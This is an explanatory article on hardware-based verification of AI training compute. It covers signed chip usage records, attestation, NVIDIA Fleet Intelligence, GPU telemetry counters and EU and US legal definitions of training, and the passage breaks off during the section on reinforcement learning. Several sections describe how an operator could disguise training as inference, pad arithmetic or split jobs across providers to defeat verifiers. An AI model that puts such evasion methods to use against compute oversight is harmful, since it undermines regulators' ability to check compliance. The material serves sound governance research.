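# The gap between what AI chips log and what they compute

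## What does a signed usage record prove?

A usage record is a signed log entry that lists what an AI chip's firmware measured over some period, such as how busy the chip was and how much arithmetic it performed. Researchers have proposed using these records to check compliance with rules on very large AI training projects, because a regulator or foreign government cannot watch every data center, and a record from the chip itself should be harder to falsify than a company's own report. But even with stronger cryptography, an hour spent training a new model can leave nearly the same record as an hour spent answering questions from the public.

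### Chips, training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations on which modern AI depends. The most common kind is the data-center graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images. It applies one operation to many pieces of data at once. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes current designs as combining thousands of compute lanes, special units for multiplying matrices, and very fast memory. Companies connect many of these chips with high-speed links so that the chips can work together on one model.

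Under most proposals for usage records, the chip's firmware or a protected part of the chip writes the entries. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip itself, beneath the operating system of the server that houses the chip (the "host"), and controls matters such as start-up and power. The chip's vendor writes and signs it.

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training is computation that changes the weights in order to improve the model, and it runs as a repeating cycle:

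- In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of example data through the model and obtains predictions. A formula turns the errors in those predictions into a single number, the loss.
- In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model layer by layer and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These values are the gradients.
- In the optimizer update, the chip adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In the simplest version each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

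Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, which is the forward pass alone. A chatbot produces its replies by inference.

Training a model and running one both rely on matrix multiplication. A typical layer multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get an output Y = XW. Training adds a backward pass with two more matrix multiplications. If G holds the gradients of the loss with respect to Y, then XᵀG gives the gradients of the weights, and GWᵀ gives the gradients passed back to the previous layer. Monfared and colleagues cite workload studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. Heavy matrix multiplication is therefore weak evidence of whether a chip is training a model or running one.

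### Why rules on training need evidence about chips

Several governments have tied legal duties to the amount of computing used in training. They usually measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must meet extra requirements, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

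Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

The operator runs the chips, and its compliance is in question. It might be an AI company with its own data center or a cloud provider that rents chips to others. The verifier reads the evidence and judges whether the operator kept the rules. It might be a national regulator or, under a treaty, an inspectorate acting for other states. The two parties' interests can conflict sharply. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the danger as a security dilemma, in which an organization that suspects its competitors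 of breaking a rule fears falling behind if it obeys, so everyone may end up racing ahead.

Chips are a good source of evidence because they are physical objects and, unlike datasets and algorithms, can't easily be copied. Few companies make them, and the largest training runs need a great many. Operators also have good reasons to keep verifiers away from their code, data and weights, which are trade secrets and sometimes contain customers' private information. Proposals therefore favor records of quantities, such as operations performed or hours of activity, over direct inspection of the work, but these records give the verifier much less information to interpret.

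### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-384 returns 384 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-384 hash. If two hashes match, a verifier can therefore be confident that the files are identical. A hash does not show what the data mean, however. For example, the hash of a file of model weights does not reveal whether the model translates Finnish or writes malware.

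A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret private key. The signer hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature fits the data. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues outline for counting computation, the chip generates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before the chip takes any measurements. The chip then signs its measurements, and a successful check confirms that they came from that device.

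Attestation uses the same tools to identify the device and the software it has loaded. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. A protected component of the device hashes the loaded software, signs the hashes together with the nonce, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the device's key back to the manufacturer, and compares the hashes with a reference list of approved versions. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an answer the device gave before someone altered the device.

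### Three claims about one log entry

Suppose that a future chip writes the following usage record. The entry is invented, and a real design would probably hold more fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Chip | 0417 |
| Firmware | version 7.2 |
| Period | 3 March, 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Entry number | 20,881 |
| Average utilization | 91% |
| Arithmetic performed | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Signature | by the private key of chip 0417 |

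A verifier who acts on this entry relies on three claims:

- **Authenticity:** chip 0417 signed exactly these values, and nobody has changed them since.
- **Accuracy:** the values match what the firmware observed during that hour.
- **Interpretation:** the verifier's conclusion about the work, for example that the chip was serving a chatbot, is correct.

Cryptography supports the authenticity claim. The verifier hashes the entry, checks the signature against the chip's public key, and checks the certificate that links this key to the manufacturer. If the operator had changed 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to 0.4 × 10¹⁸ after the chip signed the entry, the signature check would fail. The entry number adds some protection against deletion, since a jump from 20,880 to 20,882 would expose a missing hour. All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip, because someone who extracted it could sign any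 entry.

A valid signature doesn't show that a record is accurate, because the signing program signs whatever values it receives. Altered firmware could write 0.4 × 10¹⁸ before signing, and the signature would still be valid. A faulty sensor could also lead to a wrong value with a valid signature. Accuracy depends on intact firmware reading working sensors and counters. Attestation can show that the chip is running version 7.2 as the vendor released it, but not that version 7.2 is free of mistakes. Checking for those requires testing and independent review of the code.

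If the key is safe, the firmware is intact and every sensor works, then the chip was 91% busy and performed 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP between two and three o'clock, as recorded. It may have been training a language model, answering customer requests with a finished model, or running a scientific simulation that its owner had written to suit AI hardware. Depending on how the owner set up the work, any of these could produce the values in the table, and the signature would be valid in every case.

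Let C be the computation that took place, and let F(C) be the values that the firmware observes when C runs. The authenticity claim is that the chip signed a record r. The accuracy claim is that r = F(C). The interpretation claim is that some statement about C is true, such as "C was inference". Because F reduces more than a billion billion operations to a handful of numbers, a vast number of different computations lead to the same r. The record settles a statement about C only if the statement has the same answer for all of those computations. It therefore settles whether the chip performed at least 10¹⁸ FLOP, but not whether the chip was training if a training job and some other job could both have produced r.

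A record that falls short of settling the matter may still count as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the verifier should multiply the odds that the chip was training, as they stood before the record arrived, by the ratio

P(r | training) / P(r | inference).

If records like this one arose in 60% of training hours and 20% of inference hours (again invented figures), the ratio would be 3, and a verifier who started with even odds would end at three to one, or a 75% probability of training. This assumes the operator doesn't care what the record shows. An operator who wants to hide training can run it so that its records resemble those of inference, which moves the ratio toward 1. At a ratio of 1, the record is not evidence either way. Only experiments can settle how far an operator can push the ratio and what they would have to give up to do so.

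A verifier can also misjudge an honest operator. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 7.1 million entries like the one above, which 10,000 chips would generate in roughly 30 days. That total can be compared with the threshold only if all the entries belong to one training run, and no field in the table links an hour of work to a particular run, model or customer. The same total could come from hundreds of small, permitted jobs, and a verifier who added up the entries could wrongly conclude that the operator had trained a model above the threshold.

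O'Gara and colleagues divide what hardware might verify into three tasks with different technical requirements. Compute accounting is the signed measurement of activity. Workload classification tries to distinguish AI work from other work, or one stage of a model's life from another. Detailed workload verification would establish facts about the model or its training data, such as whether a dataset contained material relevant to building weapons. Signing gives better evidence of where the measurements came from in all three tasks, but classification also needs indicators that separate the categories. O'Gara and colleagues list ways an adversary might defeat those indicators, including adding irrelevant computation and spreading work over several providers, neither of which requires forging an entry.

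From here on, we assume that the authenticity and accuracy claims both hold: signing keys are secret, firmware is intact, sensors work, and every log entry is genuine. This assumption is generous, because keys and firmware are hard to defend against a determined operator who has the chips in its own building, and defending them is a research field of its own. We make it to isolate the interpretation claim, which would remain open even if that field fully succeeded.

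### What the hardware can sign at present

Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that even high-end accelerators such as the NVIDIA H100 have no built-in sealed logging, meaning a log that the machine's owner could not alter without leaving a trace. The chip does have counters for its own activity, but they write that a privileged host, meaning whoever fully controls the server, can reset, forge or suppress them. They give this as motivation for testing whether a verifier could infer a chip's activity by sending it timed puzzles, and they do not present an attack on the counters. Drawing on the engineering literature, Ansari notes that the H100's counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Using them for oversight would be the cheapest route to on-chip metering and, in his assessment, the weakest against an adversary.

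More secure meters exist as designs. Ansari rates both on-chip metering and researcher Yonadav Shavit's proposal that firmware regularly log hashes of a model's weights as still requiring research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully implement such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

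What current NVIDIA hardware does sign is evidence about its own identity and software. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* documents the process for one part of the company's GB200 NVL system, the trays that hold the switches linking its GPUs. Several components on a tray can attest. Their measurements are SHA-384 hashes of particular items:

- the software image of the tray's management controller;
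- the configuration of a programmable chip on the board;
- the start-up code of the tray's CPU, with some of its settings;
- the firmware image of the switch chips;
- the bootloaders of the switch's operating system.

Each attesting component signs its measurements with a private key that only it can access, and NVIDIA supplies a certificate chain linking that key to NVIDIA's certificate authority. Whoever requests the measurements can supply a 256-bit nonce, which the component signs along with them. The measurements cover only software and settings, not the amount of work done.

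A successful attestation would support the invented entry's rows for the chip and its firmware version, but it contains nothing about utilization or arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues note the same limit in the attestation tools from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, which verify where a workload came from and that it ran in isolation but do not reveal how it used the chip's resources.

### Fleet Intelligence

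NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a commercial product, is the closest thing to a large-scale usage log for AI chips. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional monitoring service for data-center owners, and said in the same announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) described it as a way to find faults, hot spots and underused machines in large fleets.

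The service collects two kinds of data, which differ in how much a verifier could trust them. The larger stream is telemetry, or readings taken while the chips work. A small program on each server, called the agent, sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. They cover the GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization, memory and error events, along with figures for the server's processor, disk and network (NVIDIA, 2026). The agent only reads data and cannot change the machine's settings. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, so a customer could review past utilization graphs.

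The other stream is an integrity check, which runs daily or on demand. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the GPU's own certificates authenticate, and sends them to a remote attestation service. According to NVIDIA, this service compares them with reference files that the company generates when it builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

NVIDIA describes the digital signature as applying to the integrity measurements. Its description doesn't mention the chip signing the utilization and power readings, which pass through software on a server that the operator controls. Even setting aside what the chips were used for, those readings would therefore lack the support needed to claim they are authentic. The integrity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100. Owners of H100s can enroll them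 and see their telemetry, but they get no cryptographic confirmation that the firmware is genuine.

Users of the dashboard assign their machines to "compute zones" by place, so the zone label is the customer's own statement of location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that NVIDIA had also developed software that estimates a chip's position from telemetry and network delay. Delay limits how far away a chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the request was sent, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away, and measurements from several servers in known places can narrow the area further.

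On 30 November 2026, as its chief executive prepared to answer questions from Congress about chips reaching China, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. NVIDIA described the service as a tool with which customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said that the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

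According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), the announcement left unclear when the duty would begin, which chip generations it would cover, and what would happen to a provider that refused. The question of generations matters because the integrity check does not extend to the H100.

NVIDIA says the new requirement is meant to combat smuggling and diversion, which requires knowing only that a chip is genuine and in a permitted place. Its account does not mention the purpose of the work done on the chip. Two other measures in the same statement concern who is using the chips. NVIDIA is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, which cover customers who use chips through the cloud, at all its locations worldwide. It is also forming a national security team whose tasks, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens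 AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, include a "national security risk evaluation of products, services and customers". As NVIDIA describes them, neither measure would require a provider to report how much computing a customer did or whether any of it was training.

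## What do the logged quantities measure, and what do they leave out?

The invented record for chip 0417 held two measurements, the chip's utilization and the amount of arithmetic it performed. A real design could add memory use, traffic between chips, energy, and hashes of the programs and data on the chip. Today's counters record physical events, such as an instruction starting or a byte crossing a link. Each event has an exact definition, and unrelated jobs can produce events that meet it equally well.

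NVIDIA exposes its counters through two software tools. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) supplies basic readings, which the command-line program nvidia-smi displays. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects more detailed hardware counters across large fleets of GPUs.

### Operation counts

An ideal operation counter would go up by one for every addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Multiplying a b×m matrix X by an m×n matrix W takes bmn multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2bmn FLOP. A training step on this layer calculates XW in the forward pass, then XᵀG and GWᵀ in the backward pass, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to XW. Each of the three products takes about 2bmn FLOP. The optimizer update adds a few operations per weight, which is negligible when b is large. One training step therefore takes about 6bmn FLOP, the same as inference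 on three batches of the same size, so a reading of 6bmn is consistent with either.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use the same ratio, with the backward pass taking about twice as much computation as the forward pass. They treat the extra computation as a physical constraint on anyone trying to disguise training, and use a classifier that combines several readings to exploit it. The constraint helps only if the verifier already knows how much inference the operator was doing, because the extra operations look like any others.

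NVIDIA's *Profiling* does not define a DCGM metric for the running total of operations. The closest metric is "tensor activity", the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units were active. A verifier could estimate a total by multiplying this fraction by the chip's peak rate and the length of the period. In NVIDIA's example, a test program on an A100 (a data-center GPU from the generation before the H100) holds tensor activity at about 0.93 while performing about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Scaling this to full activity gives about 272 trillion. But integer matrix instructions also count as tensor activity, so the conversion to FLOP works only if the log also records the number format.

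### What 10²⁶ operations could be

Suppose that a chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.16 million chip-days,

or 10,000 chips working for 116 days.

An operator whose logs add up to 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained one very large model, or a hundred models at 10²⁴ FLOP each, all a factor of ten below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It may also have trained nothing and used the chips to generate text with existing models. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for 500 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 trillion a day for 116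 days. A large company serving the public could plausibly produce that much text.

The count is much better evidence that a large training run did not happen than that one did. No project can have used more operations than the total across all the operator's chips, so if that total is 10²⁴, nobody trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model on them. But a total of 10²⁶ is compatible with no training at all.

A verifier can set a rough ceiling on computation without a log. An operator with 1,000 of these chips can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which rules out a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If accurate counters show that the chips ran at 20% of their maximum rate, the ceiling drops to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the EU threshold. These ceilings cover only the chips that report. A developer with more chips elsewhere, or with accounts at several cloud providers, could exceed them.

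The ceiling depends on numerical precision. A FLOP is one operation whatever the length of the numbers, but chips process shorter numbers faster. As a rough rule, halving the length doubles the rate, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers could perform 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers and reach 10²⁶ in about 580,000 chip-days. A verifier who used the 16-bit speed would calculate a ceiling half as high as it should be. Integer arithmetic creates a larger gap, because developers often convert finished models to integer formats to make inference cheaper, and a counter limited to floating-point operations would miss that work entirely. NVIDIA has separate counters for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so a record could list work by format. A ceiling is reliable only if it covers every format the chip supports.

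An operator can add pointless arithmetic, but it can't perform a calculation without the counter going up, so padding leaves the ceiling valid. Padding does weaken any conclusion about what the chip was computing. The A100 test program loads the matrix units almost fully with no AI model involved, so a high count alone doesn't show that a model was running. The puzzles that Monfared and colleagues propose for detecting activity would also add to the count, because one version has the chip multiply large pseudorandom matrices. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass, so two honest runs that produce the same model can have different operation counts.

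### Utilization

Most dashboards show GPU utilization, which NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines as the share of the latest sample period in which the GPU was running at least one kernel. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between one-sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. Utilization doesn't measure how much of the GPU the kernels use. The A100 has 108 multiprocessors, the blocks into which its compute lanes are grouped. A trivial kernel that runs continuously on one of them gives a utilization of 100%, and so does a training run that uses all 108.

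DCGM's counters are more informative. NVIDIA defines the main ones as follows.

| Counter | What it measures | What a reading of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time with at least one group of threads present, averaged over all multiprocessors | Every multiprocessor had threads present throughout, even if they were waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix units were active | One matrix instruction every other cycle |
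| 16-bit and 32-bit activity | Share of cycles in which the units for that format were active | One instruction every other cycle |
| Memory bandwidth utilization | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | A memory instruction every cycle; about 0.8 is the practical maximum |

Multiprocessor activity would expose the trivial kernel, which would score about 0.01, while the training run would score near 1. But the counters are averages, so different workloads can produce the same value. According to NVIDIA's guide, a tensor activity of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the multiprocessors running at full capacity, all of them running at a fifth of capacity, or all of them running at full capacity for a fifth of the time. DCGM reports once a second by default and at most ten times a second, while a record like the one for chip 0417 would average over an hour. Over that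 hour, training that alternates between intense calculation and waiting could have the same average as a steady stream of customer requests. According to NVIDIA, the metrics are "not a kernel trace", and they do not identify which kernel or line of code caused a value.

Several counters together narrow down what a chip could be computing. In the A100 example, the memory column stays at 0.000 while tensor activity is 0.93. This would be strange for either training or inference with a large model, which has to fetch its weights from memory. A verifier with only the tensor figure would have no reason to be suspicious.

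There is little published evidence on the accuracy of utilization readings, and some of it is anecdotal. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal*, a developer compared NVML's utilization with a value calculated from detailed kernel timing records and found NVML's figure consistently higher. A reply in another thread, *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, states that the figures for individual processes on a shared GPU are not accurate. This inaccuracy matters if a verifier wants to know which customer a chip was working for.

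NVIDIA's manuals list other causes of odd readings. According to Arch Linux's copy of the *nvidia-smi* manual, utilization can read high while the driver starts up because the chip is clearing its memory. Some detailed counters cannot run at the same time on certain GPUs, so DCGM switches between them and estimates their values from samples, which can produce zeros if the user requests readings too often. DCGM also returns blanks when an engineer pauses it to use another diagnostic tool, as NVIDIA recommends for routine work. A genuine log may therefore contain zeros or gaps that have an innocent cause.

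### Memory use and traffic

"Memory used" and "memory utilization" measure different things. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* defines used memory on Linux servers as the sum of the memory allocated by all active channels (programs' connections to the device). The value changes when a program reserves or releases memory, whether or not the program puts anything there. A program that reserves 70 gigabytes and fills five gives the same reading as one that fills all 70. The figure is even less reliable on systems where the operating system manages the GPU's memory together with the server's, because the operating system typically keeps memory after a program has ended.

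NVML's memory utilization is the percentage of the sample period in which the chip was reading or writing its memory, so it can be zero even when the memory is nearly full. DCGM's version counts the cycles in which data moved, which is a better measure of the volume of data. Neither metric records what the data were. Training reads and writes weights, gradients and stored intermediate results. Inference on long documents also moves a lot of data, because the chip repeatedly reads the weights and a store of earlier calculations about the text. Training and this kind of inference could therefore both keep memory busy for half of all cycles.

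Training tends to need more memory than inference for the same model, because it stores gradients and often optimizer values too. But a verifier can't use this difference to tell the two apart without knowing the model's size. Training a model with 7 billion weights and running one with 30 billion might both take 60 gigabytes.

### Traffic between chips

O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced models, which makes traffic attractive to log. NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over fast links called NVLink, and communicate with the rest of the server mainly over a standard connection called PCIe. DCGM reports the bytes per second sent and received on each. The PCIe figure includes the headers that the protocol adds to each message, but the NVLink figure does not. Sending one gigabyte in a short burst or evenly over a second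 gives the same reading of one gigabyte per second.

Chips that train a model together usually exchange gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same update. Chips that run a model too large for any one of them exchange the intermediate results of each layer. Both kinds of exchange can be heavy and regular, and the counters record only their volume, so heavy traffic doesn't distinguish training a model from running one. Light traffic doesn't rule out training, because a small model can train on a single chip.

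PCIe readings also depend on the tool. NVML measures PCIe traffic over a 20-millisecond interval. Rahman and Tajdari collected this reading once a second, which was enough for their experiments but covers only 2% of the time. A hardware log could instead keep a running total, which would include the traffic between samples. Some newer systems connect the GPU to the server's processor by a different route, and according to the nvidia-smi manual, PCIe figures on those systems may not represent the main flow of data.

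### Energy

A chip uses electricity even when it is idle. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a counter that adds up energy in millijoules, and a program finds the energy used over a period by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one. According to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025), the count covers the time since the driver, the software that controls the GPU, was last reloaded. A separate reading gives power in watts, averaged over the past second on most recent NVIDIA chips but not on the A100.

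A chip that serves customers at a steady 500 watts for an hour uses 500 watt-hours, and so does a chip that trains at 700 watts for 40 minutes and then waits at 100 watts for 20. Readings over short intervals would distinguish the two cases, but an hourly total would not. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) reports that the energy counter covers the whole device and cannot attribute energy to one kernel in a combined job. The paper measured about 77 watts of constant draw on an A100, which it had to subtract to estimate the energy used by the work itself.

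Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) report the most detailed test of the built-in sensors in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They ran a load that switched between high and low power on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They also compared the readings with an external power meter for about 20 cards they had at hand. They found two kinds of error.

Calibration is one source of error in the power readings. The sensor measures current through small resistors that vary slightly between cards, and in most cases its reading was within 5% of the external meter's. NVIDIA had claimed an accuracy of 5 watts in its documentation, but a 5% error on a 700-watt H100 would be 35 watts. The error stays nearly constant for a given card, so comparisons between jobs on one chip are more reliable than comparisons between chips. Errors across thousands of chips might partly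 cancel out, though Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

The other error is in timing. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds but averages over only 25 of them, so the reading misses three-quarters of the chip's activity. The H100's "instant" reading behaves the same way, while its default reading averages over a full second. In one A100 test with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays, so that different parts of the load fell inside the measured window, reduced this to below 5%.

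These timing errors should matter less for an hourly record, because most of them average out over tens of thousands of samples. They matter more to a verifier trying to recognize the short cycle of a training step. *Kareus* (2026), a study of energy savings in training, found that readings became stable only after the researchers repeated each piece of work for five seconds.

Researchers disagree about whether the energy counter has the same timing fault. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* applies Yang and colleagues' findings to the counter and therefore uses a special measuring procedure. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact for its purposes because the hardware adds up the energy itself. Yang and colleagues calculated energy from power readings, so their experiment doesn't settle the question. They also tested nothing newer than the Hopper generation,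 and their figures may not carry over to Blackwell chips. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), AMD's MI250X updates its energy total every millisecond, but AMD does not document the period over which the chip averages its power readings.

The software for *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* follows a useful rule for log design. It stores each energy figure with a note saying whether it came from the hardware counter or from sampled power. It records "None" when neither method works, and never accepts a zero as a measurement. If a usage record had such a field, the verifier would at least know how large an error to expect.

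Energy use, like an operation count, can set an upper limit on how much arithmetic a chip performed, because a chip that drew very little power cannot have done much. High energy use is weaker evidence of heavy work. The nvidia-smi manual describes power smoothing, a feature that limits sudden swings in the electricity demand of large data centers by setting a floor, or minimum, on a chip's power. In the manual's example, a module with a 1,000-watt maximum and a 50% floor draws at least 500 watts. While that floor applies, a chip doing little work can use as much energy as a busier one.

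### Hashes of memory contents

Firmware could also hash a region of the chip's memory, such as the one that holds a model's weights, and sign the result. Shavit's proposal for regular logs of weight hashes relies on this. Any change to the region will change the next hash, unless the old contents have been restored by then.

If two readings of a chip's weight hash taken an hour apart match, the chip may have spent the hour answering questions with a fixed model, or training a different model in another part of its memory. If the hashes differ, the operator may have trained the model, loaded another one, or converted the same weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The hashes also don't show how much the weights changed, because a training step that moves each weight by a millionth changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model.

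The firmware also has to know where the weights are. Nothing in memory marks which numbers are weights, and the operator's software decides which addresses hold them and which hold temporary results that change constantly during ordinary inference. A weight snapshot is much more useful if the verifier can get the underlying data and repeat the work that supposedly led from one snapshot to the next.

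### Hashes of the loaded program

A hash of the machine code the chip loads seems closer to what a verifier wants, since the program determines what the chip does. But the hash changes whenever the chip loads different code, even if the difference has no effect.

Training and inference share much of their code, since one library routine can calculate XW, XᵀG and GWᵀ. A hash of that routine therefore doesn't show which was running. A hash of everything the chip loaded would be more informative, because ordinary training software also includes code for the optimizer update. But the effect of that code depends on its data. For example, a program might end each cycle with the update w − ηg and read η from a settings file. The program trains the model if η is 0.001 but leaves the weights unchanged if η is 0, and its hash is the same in both cases. More generally, a program can read a list of instructions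 as data and carry them out, as a web browser does with the code in a page. Approving such a program means approving anything those instructions could make it do.

This is one reason that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which proposes a separate processor to check an accelerator's work, lists access to the accelerator's workload data as a basic requirement.

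Programs that do the same thing can also have different hashes. Compiling the same source code with a newer compiler usually produces different machine code, and so does adding an instruction that has no effect. A list of banned hashes would therefore be almost worthless. A list of approved hashes is harder to get around, but every routine software update would need new approval, and AI developers change their code constantly.

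### Rice's theorem

Hashes can't show what a program does, and Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a verifier can learn by reading the program instead. For any question about what a program computes, no general method gives the correct answer for every program, unless that answer is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines or has a certain hash, and these remain easy to answer.

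Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever trains a model. For any program P, they could write a program Q that first runs P and then trains a small model. Q trains a model only if P eventually finishes, so testing Q would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program, so the perfect test can't exist.

The theorem leaves a verifier several options. It assumes a computer with unlimited memory and time, but a verifier might ask only what a program did on one chip in one hour, which someone could in principle answer by rerunning the program with the same data. It also allows a test that sometimes answers "don't know", which a cautious verifier could treat as a refusal.

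The theorem does not rule out a reliable test for a restricted class of programs either. Suppose the verifier accepts only programs written as a fixed list of operations from a short menu, with no open-ended loops and with every input and output labeled. Every such program must finish, and a checker can go down the list and see whether any operation writes to the memory that holds the weights, because the labels show where each operation writes. Ordinary AI work may fit this form fairly well, since a neural network is largely a fixed sequence of matrix operations. Petrie and Aarne include declared computation graphs, which describe the operations and how they connect, among their options. The operator would have to write or convert its software to fit, and the hardware would have to block all other programs.

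## Which computations count as training?

If every chip accepted only programs of this restricted kind and logged each operation truthfully, a verifier could see every forward pass, backward pass and write to a model's weights. It might still be unable to tell whether an operator had crossed a legal threshold, because lawmakers have not defined training by those events. Under current EU guidance, a developer should count some computation that changes no weights and may leave out some that changes them repeatedly.

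### How current rules count

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the first long training run on a large body of data, which gives the model its general abilities.

The European Commission (2025) set out its interpretation that July in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As a general rule, developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission also gives examples of computing that they need not count:

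- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model;
- research whose only contribution is what people learned from it;
- the training of an older model from which the new one learns;
- the training of helper models, such as those that score a model's answers;
- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026.

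California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or learning from an older model.

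New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same wording as California's law on which computations count as training.

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter under Executive Order 14110. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) repeats the order's demand for information on "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" powerful models. It also covers anyone who owns a large enough computing cluster, whatever they use it for. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

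Because of the Commission's exclusions, a chip's operation counter can show more operations than count toward the legal total. A developer who recalculates all the intermediate results of the forward pass performs about 8 FLOP per weight for each token of training text, while the Commission's formula for large language models gives 6. An accurate counter could therefore reach 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model whose legal total is about 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

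Developers may also estimate the total from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average utilization, which has to be measured as a share of peak speed. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips at 50% utilization come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using 95% from an ordinary dashboard instead would almost double the estimate. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

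### Reinforcement learning

Developers often continue a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, such as a math problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new weights. Writing the attempts is inference by the usual definition.

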